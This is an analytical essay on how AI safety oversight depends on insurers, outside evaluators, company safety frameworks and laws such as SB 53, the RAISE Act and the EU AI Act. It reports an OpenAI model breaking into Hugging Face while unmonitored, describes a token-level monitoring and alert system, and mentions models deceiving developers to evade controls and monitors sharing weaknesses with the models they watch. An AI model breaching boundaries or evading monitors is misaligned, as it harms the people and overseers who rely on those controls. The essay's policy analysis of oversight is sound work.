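American vaccine makers lost affordable liability cover in the 1980s, after parents claimed that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) had caused brain damage. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court recounted that DTP makers faced only nine new suits over the vaccine from 1978 to 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

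When Lederle had production problems in 1984, it had few competitors left to make up the shortfall. That December federal health officials asked doctors to postpone the fourth and fifth vaccine doses so that babies could have their first three. In 1986 Lederle raised its price from about $4 a dose to more than $11 and set aside $8 of that for lawsuits.

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in October 1986, and its compensation programme opened in October 1988, about four years after the shortage began. Families must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer, but the programme doesn't require them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, which total more than $5 billion.

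Insurers played a smaller part here than they did in 2002. They made it harder for manufacturers to stay, but the lawsuits were the main problem. Even manufacturers with full cover might have left, because their premiums would have risen sharply. AI may follow the same pattern. If AI lawsuits keep increasing, cheaper insurance won't protect developers or their customers for long.

The law kept vaccines available, but it may have weakened the pressure to improve them. In *Bruesewitz*, the court ruled that the law bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that nobody would make sure manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. A similar law for AI developers could keep their products on sale while removing one reason to make those products safer.

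### From $100 billion to trillions

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. In this scenario, insurers suddenly withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI, regulators clamp down and investors pull out. The loss estimate comes from other researchers' models of catastrophic cyberattacks, not from a model of an AI disaster.

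Their figures for September 2001 suggest a much smaller effect. In 2026 dollars, they put the direct loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would bring the total cost to $270 billion. A total of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30. Government help kept the 2001 ratio down, but it is unlikely to have reduced it elevenfold.

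Another test of the scenario is how much the country would lose if it stopped benefiting from AI. Trout and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will raise US output by up to 5.4% over ten years. If that gain builds up evenly in a $30 trillion economy, losing all of it for the first five years would cost about $2.4 trillion. Trout and colleagues also use a projection that puts technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $400 billion a year, which comes to $2 trillion over five years.

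A disaster could cause trillions in losses, but only if it stopped almost all use of AI or caused a wider financial crash. Insurers could make either outcome somewhat more likely by withdrawing cover. Frightened investors and customers would probably cause most of the damage, and they might leave even if every policy still covered AI.

AIUC's more modest claim is that the US economy could miss out on about $200 billion over a decade without insurers' help. To get this number, AIUC assumed that insurers could raise the country's score on an AI readiness index from 0.71 to 0.79, then scaled the expected gains from AI in proportion. No data show that insurers can raise the score at all.

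### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is the most relevant test of whether insurers would make AI safer, because it also involves a fast-changing technology and human attackers. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had mostly failed to improve their customers' security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and rarely enforced their own requirements. They may also have helped to finance the criminals by paying ransoms.

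Competition explains much of this. An insurer that demands expensive security measures loses customers to one that doesn't, particularly when cover is cheap and plentiful. Insurers eventually agreed to require some basic measures, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for another proof of identity besides a password. Trout and colleagues think that requiring these earlier might have reduced the surge in ransomware that pushed up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

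The cyber insurance market is also still small. Premiums reached about $16 billion a year worldwide, and insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses from an average breach. A customer that bears most of a loss already has good reason to prevent it, so the insurer's demands may add little.

AIUC is trying a stricter approach by selling cover only to companies whose AI agents meet AIUC-1, a safety standard that requires outside tests every quarter. But AIUC also maintains the standard, and it would sell more policies if the standard were easier to meet. It will face the same pressure as cyber insurers if competitors offer AI cover without the tests.

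Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool incident data and agree on minimum standards so that they don't undercut one another. They concede that each insurer would rather keep its data to itself. Cyber insurers did not form a partnership to share incident data until 2021, more than two decades after the first cyber policies.

### Whether insurers are a keystone for AI safety yet

Insurers barely restrain the use of AI, so little restraint is lost when they withdraw cover. The silent cover they are withdrawing did not require AI safeguards, so ending it removes a source of compensation without making customers much less cautious. Some customers may become more careful once they have to pay for their own mistakes. But a small company with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, whether its AI system does $2 million or $20 million of damage, and its victims would go without the rest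 of what it owed them.

Frontier developers, whose models could do the most harm, depend on insurers even less. OpenAI has kept releasing models even though it reportedly has only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims against it. Anthropic paid its $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. No insurer could stop either company from launching a model by refusing to cover it.

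The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right about compensation, but if the new market copies cyber insurance too closely, insurers could pay claims reliably and still do little to improve safety.

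The lack of strict insurers may matter more than the loss of lax ones. Nuclear insurers hired their own engineers and inspected plants, and in the 1970s they estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report from the same period gave a figure of once in every 20,000 years. According to Trout and colleagues, the insurers were much closer, although they had little data. AI has no comparable group that would lose large sums of money if its risk estimates were wrong.

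Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. This requirement would give insurers power over frontier developers, because a developer that no insurer would accept could not legally operate. It would also quickly make insurers a keystone. If they all withdrew after one disaster, the government would have to halt every developer, waive the rule or provide the cover itself.

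In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access to some of them and many public tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Insurers would therefore depend on evaluators such as METR and CAISI to assess the models they cover, and could lose much of their ability to set prices if those evaluators closed or stopped publishing.

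## Which safety practices would survive the loss of a role

An insurer that relied on METR's or CAISI's findings would depend on work that developers mostly allow voluntarily. Many other safety practices are as easy to end. When the people who carry out a practice leave, its survival depends largely on why the company had them doing it. If a law requires the work, the company has to find someone else to do it. If a contract requires it, the work lasts as long as the contract. If the company chose to do it voluntarily, the company can stop.

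| Practice | Who carries it out | What it rests on | If those people left tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | Developers' own testers, with help from government institutes and private evaluators | Law in the EU; elsewhere mostly company choice and voluntary agreements | Some testing would continue, perhaps of worse quality |
| Release decisions | Executives, advised by safety staff | Company choice, though the EU can restrict a model | Launches would continue with weaker advice |
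| Monitoring of models in use | Developers' safety and security staff | Mostly company choice | Alerts would continue, with fewer people able to judge them |
| Outside review | METR and a few other evaluators | Agreements and company policy | It might stop |
| Incident reporting | Developers' incident and legal staff | Law | The duty would remain, but the company might miss incidents |
| Published risk reports | Developers' safety staff | Law for a basic report, company policy for a fuller one | Basic reports would continue |

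### Practices that rest on a company's choice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests of every covered model before release, and deeper ones when the Safety Advisory Group asks for them. But OpenAI promises to use outside testers only "when available and feasible". If all of them shut down, OpenAI could still release its next model without breaking its own rules.

Release decisions depend even more on the company. OpenAI's executives can reject the advisory group's recommendation. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy commits Anthropic to keeping the officer role but sets no deadline for replacing an officer who leaves.

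In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its framework to Astra, an upcoming model, because it had early evidence that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level the framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and let work on Astra resume only in more secure environments.

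OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that rating, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. OpenAI was therefore revising the rules for its most dangerous model while developing that model. The company lost time and money by pausing, but no American regulator could have ordered the pause or made it longer.

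OpenAI also chose whether to monitor its models, and it was not monitoring the one that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what that model could do. Since then OpenAI has built a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

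If the safety staff left, the detectors would keep running, but the alerts would go to people less able to judge them. The system also uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so it would be tempting to cut when chips are short.

Outside review mostly depends on agreements such as those that let METR work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's policy adds one firm requirement, that at least one outside reviewer examine any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted in its public version. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which appears to be the same threshold that makes a model "highly capable". If so, the policy now requires outside review whenever Anthropic significantly redacts a risk report.

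The policy also bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic, or who live with, are related to or are in a relationship with anyone who works there. These rules protect reviewers' independence but leave fewer possible replacements for METR, and the policy doesn't cover what happens if no suitable reviewer is available.

Company policies can also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and some changes reduced oversight while others increased it. In the February version, the company promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. In the July version, 3.4, it promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. But in April, the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, approve the choice of outside reviewers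 and request extra reviews (Anthropic, 2026).

### How one company's retreat could reach the others

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allow for the possibility that rivals will take less care.

| Framework | What has to happen | What the company may then do | Limits |
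|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms this | Require weaker safeguards against that kind of danger | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A competitor is close behind, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all such competitors can contain catastrophic risk | Go ahead without meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry | Its own plans still apply, and the board and the trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |
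| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt its own | No minimum level of protection |

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards. Anthropic's terms instead list two situations in which it must delay a highly capable model until the model is safe enough: when Anthropic has a clear lead, and when all its close competitors have strong safety measures. It makes no such promise in other situations, so if it has no clear lead, one close competitor without strong safety measures is enough to free it from the commitment. Version 3.4 adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but leaves the decision to the company.

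Google DeepMind (2025) has the loosest wording, because it makes the company's use of its own protocols depend on what the rest of the field does. Google has revised the framework twice since. A review of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stricter security standard but calls its new governance section thin and finds limited accountability to outsiders.

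Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore affect a decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements, and OpenAI would then have no change to announce.

An invented example shows how far a weakening could spread. Three developers all have OpenAI's clause, and their safeguards score 90, 80 and 70 out of 100. A fourth company then releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 30. All three can now cite that company and lower their own safeguards to just above 30. They can't push one another any lower, because OpenAI's clause, unlike Google's, requires each developer to stay above the company it cites.

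The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should stop the fall much earlier, but each developer judges only its own effect. Suppose the newcomer's model creates a 2% chance of disaster each year, and each of the other three developers would add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its safety practices. Each could reasonably call its own addition small, but together they would raise the chance to 2.6%, an increase of nearly a third.

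### Has it happened?

Developers copy from one another. Footnotes in OpenAI's 2025 framework cite Anthropic's policy as a parallel for OpenAI's safety reports, and Meta's as having helped shape the criteria for which dangers to track. These borrowings added structure to OpenAI's rules without weakening them.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best candidate for a weakening that spread. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

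So Anthropic itself gives competition as a reason. It does not blame any particular rival's framework, though, and it concedes in its policy that the situation it fears most, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff adds that earlier versions warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning many previous commitments. Both can be right, because a company can follow the detailed terms of its policy and still disappoint people who had relied on its main commitments.

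OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). But there is no public sign that OpenAI has used it, and using it would require an announcement. OpenAI added protections in August 2026 after its own accident and test results.

The evidence supports a common cause better than a chain reaction. All three companies face the same competition, which could have produced similar clauses even if none had read the others' frameworks. A clearer case of a chain reaction would be a company that lowered a specific safeguard and named the rival's release that prompted it.

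### What the law would require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than two years' pay for the head of Preparedness job that OpenAI advertised in 2025.

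If a developer lost its safety team, SB 53 would not require the company to rebuild it. The company would still have to follow its framework, so its obligations would depend largely on the commitments in that document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, commits the company to maintaining teams that respond to incidents, so closing those teams would break the commitment. OpenAI could rewrite the framework, but it would have to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

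Losing an evaluator would not violate any commitment in that document, because OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but the developer can lawfully report that none did.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but its main protections cover those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company that dissolved its safety team would have fewer employees with those protections.

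The law's rules on reporting incidents are narrower than they sound. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident on the law's list involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so only this last kind could apply, and lawyers could argue either way. The attack lasted four days, so a report on day 15 could not have stopped it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that supervision after the event works badly for AI systems that act on their own.

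New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow safety protocols, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act would not force a company to replace a lost safety team or evaluator either, but it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports, so someone outside the company would be responsible for noticing the loss.

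The EU's AI Act is the strongest of the three. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company without a safety team would still have to do this work.

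OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details, but Meta has not. Signatories must give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. If they can't find any after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, they may go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

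Of the three regimes, only this one has a provision for the loss of evaluators, and it lets the release proceed. The exception is reasonable when a small company can't find a tester in time. But if METR and its few competitors all closed, every signatory could use the exception at once. They would still have some help from a model safety framework, based largely on the code, that METR (2025) has put in the public domain.

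The laws also depend on the company frameworks they are supposed to back up. GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. The link is especially close in California, because a developer that writes a weaker framework has less to comply with. California's law may not be permanent either, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

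### How banks plan for a lost supplier

Financial regulators assume that suppliers will fail. Under the British rules, as described in *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a bank must identify its important services, map what each one depends on, and set an "impact tolerance", the longest or worst disruption it will accept. It must then show that it would stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions.

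The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has similar rules for technology. Before a bank hands a critical function to a supplier, it must consider how hard that supplier would be to replace, and it needs a plan for leaving. DORA also lets European authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain's Treasury can also designate critical third parties, and Shelby reports that commentators expect these to include major AI and cloud companies.

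These rules protect banks that use AI rather than the safety work behind the models, but a developer could apply the same method to an evaluator. Suppose the developer releases a major model every two months, and a replacement evaluator would need six months to get access and learn the company's systems. The developer would release three models unchecked in that time. If it will accept at most one, it needs a second evaluator that could take over in less than four months, or it has to delay its releases.

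Shelby also identifies a problem with measuring disruption by time alone. A model that decides on loans can keep answering on schedule while its decisions get worse, perhaps because the bank has started to attract a different kind of customer, and measures of availability would not detect the decline. A safety team that keeps its headcount but loses its most experienced people could fail in the same way. One way to detect this would be to plant known faults in a model from time to time and count how many the team finds. A large drop in that count would show that the role had weakened, even if nobody had left.

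The comparison with finance fails because the incentives differ. A bank that loses its payment system wants a replacement immediately because its customers can't pay their bills, whereas a developer that loses a critical evaluator may be relieved. The people who lose protection are mostly outside the company and may never hear about it. A continuity rule for evaluators would therefore need to penalize the developer, most simply by banning it from releasing a model until somebody qualified has checked it.

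### When the backup fails too

Backups cost money, but outside review is cheap by the industry's standards. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time, and a second team could repeat it for much less than a developer spends on computing. Qualified people are harder to find than money, and they would have to set aside other work to check what others had already done. As with labelling companies, each additional review team also increases the risk of a leak.

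Duplicates also add less protection if they share a method. Suppose an evaluator misses 20% of dangerous flaws, and half of those misses happen because its method can't detect the flaw at all. If its other misses are random, adding a second evaluator with the same method would cut the share of flaws that go undetected to about 11%, and adding a third would cut it only to about 10%. A second evaluator with an unrelated method and the same 20% miss rate would cut it to 4%.

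Evaluators that share donors can also lose funding at the same time, even if their methods differ. Shared models may become the most serious problem. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a monitoring model is closely related to the model it monitors, the two may have the same weaknesses, and adding more monitors of the same kind would help little.

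Having more evaluators can weaken the pressure on a developer. A company has to answer criticism from its only outside reviewer, but if it has four, it can quote the most favorable one. Each reviewer may also work less carefully, believing that another will catch whatever it misses.

A standby team is therefore most valuable where a loss would do damage before anyone could react. Monitoring powerful models is one such case, because an alert that a model is breaking out of its test environment needs a response within an hour. Elsewhere a delay is often cheaper protection, since a release can usually wait a month for an evaluator. But a delay protects people only if the company can't waive it when a competitor is about to launch.

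### Government evaluators inside companies

Federal law could take that choice away from developers. *Transformer*'s *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, so California's rules would still apply if the federal regulator became weak.

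Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

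The SAFE AI Act would fix the biggest weakness of METR's position by barring companies from ending an evaluator's access because they disliked a report. Liability would also give developers a reason to keep monitoring their models, and insurers do not yet give them one.

However, evaluators would then depend on the government. Like CAISI, they could lose staff or the freedom to publish, and this could happen at every frontier developer on the same day. The draft would be safer if it guaranteed the evaluators' funding, required them to publish what they could, and kept private evaluators working alongside them.

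It would also need a much larger budget than CAISI has. The government would need 72 evaluators to place six, as many as METR's team at Anthropic, in each of the twelve companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2025. At an assumed $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $22 million a year, more than twice CAISI's budget. That is a small sum for the US government, but recruiting 72 experts would be difficult because developers pay much more.

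Schiff's approach has an advantage if the regulator is neglected. When approval is compulsory, an understaffed office delays launches, which gives developers a reason to lobby for more staff. A staff shortage need not delay launches if evaluators only inspect. But a long queue for approval would put pressure on the government to approve models without reading the evidence, particularly if a Chinese competitor had just released something better.

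OpenAI supports some of these ideas. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI could adopt this rule by itself, but it has good reason to want a law, because a law would also bind its competitors.

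Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from about July 2028, and until then evaluators would still need the developers' permission.
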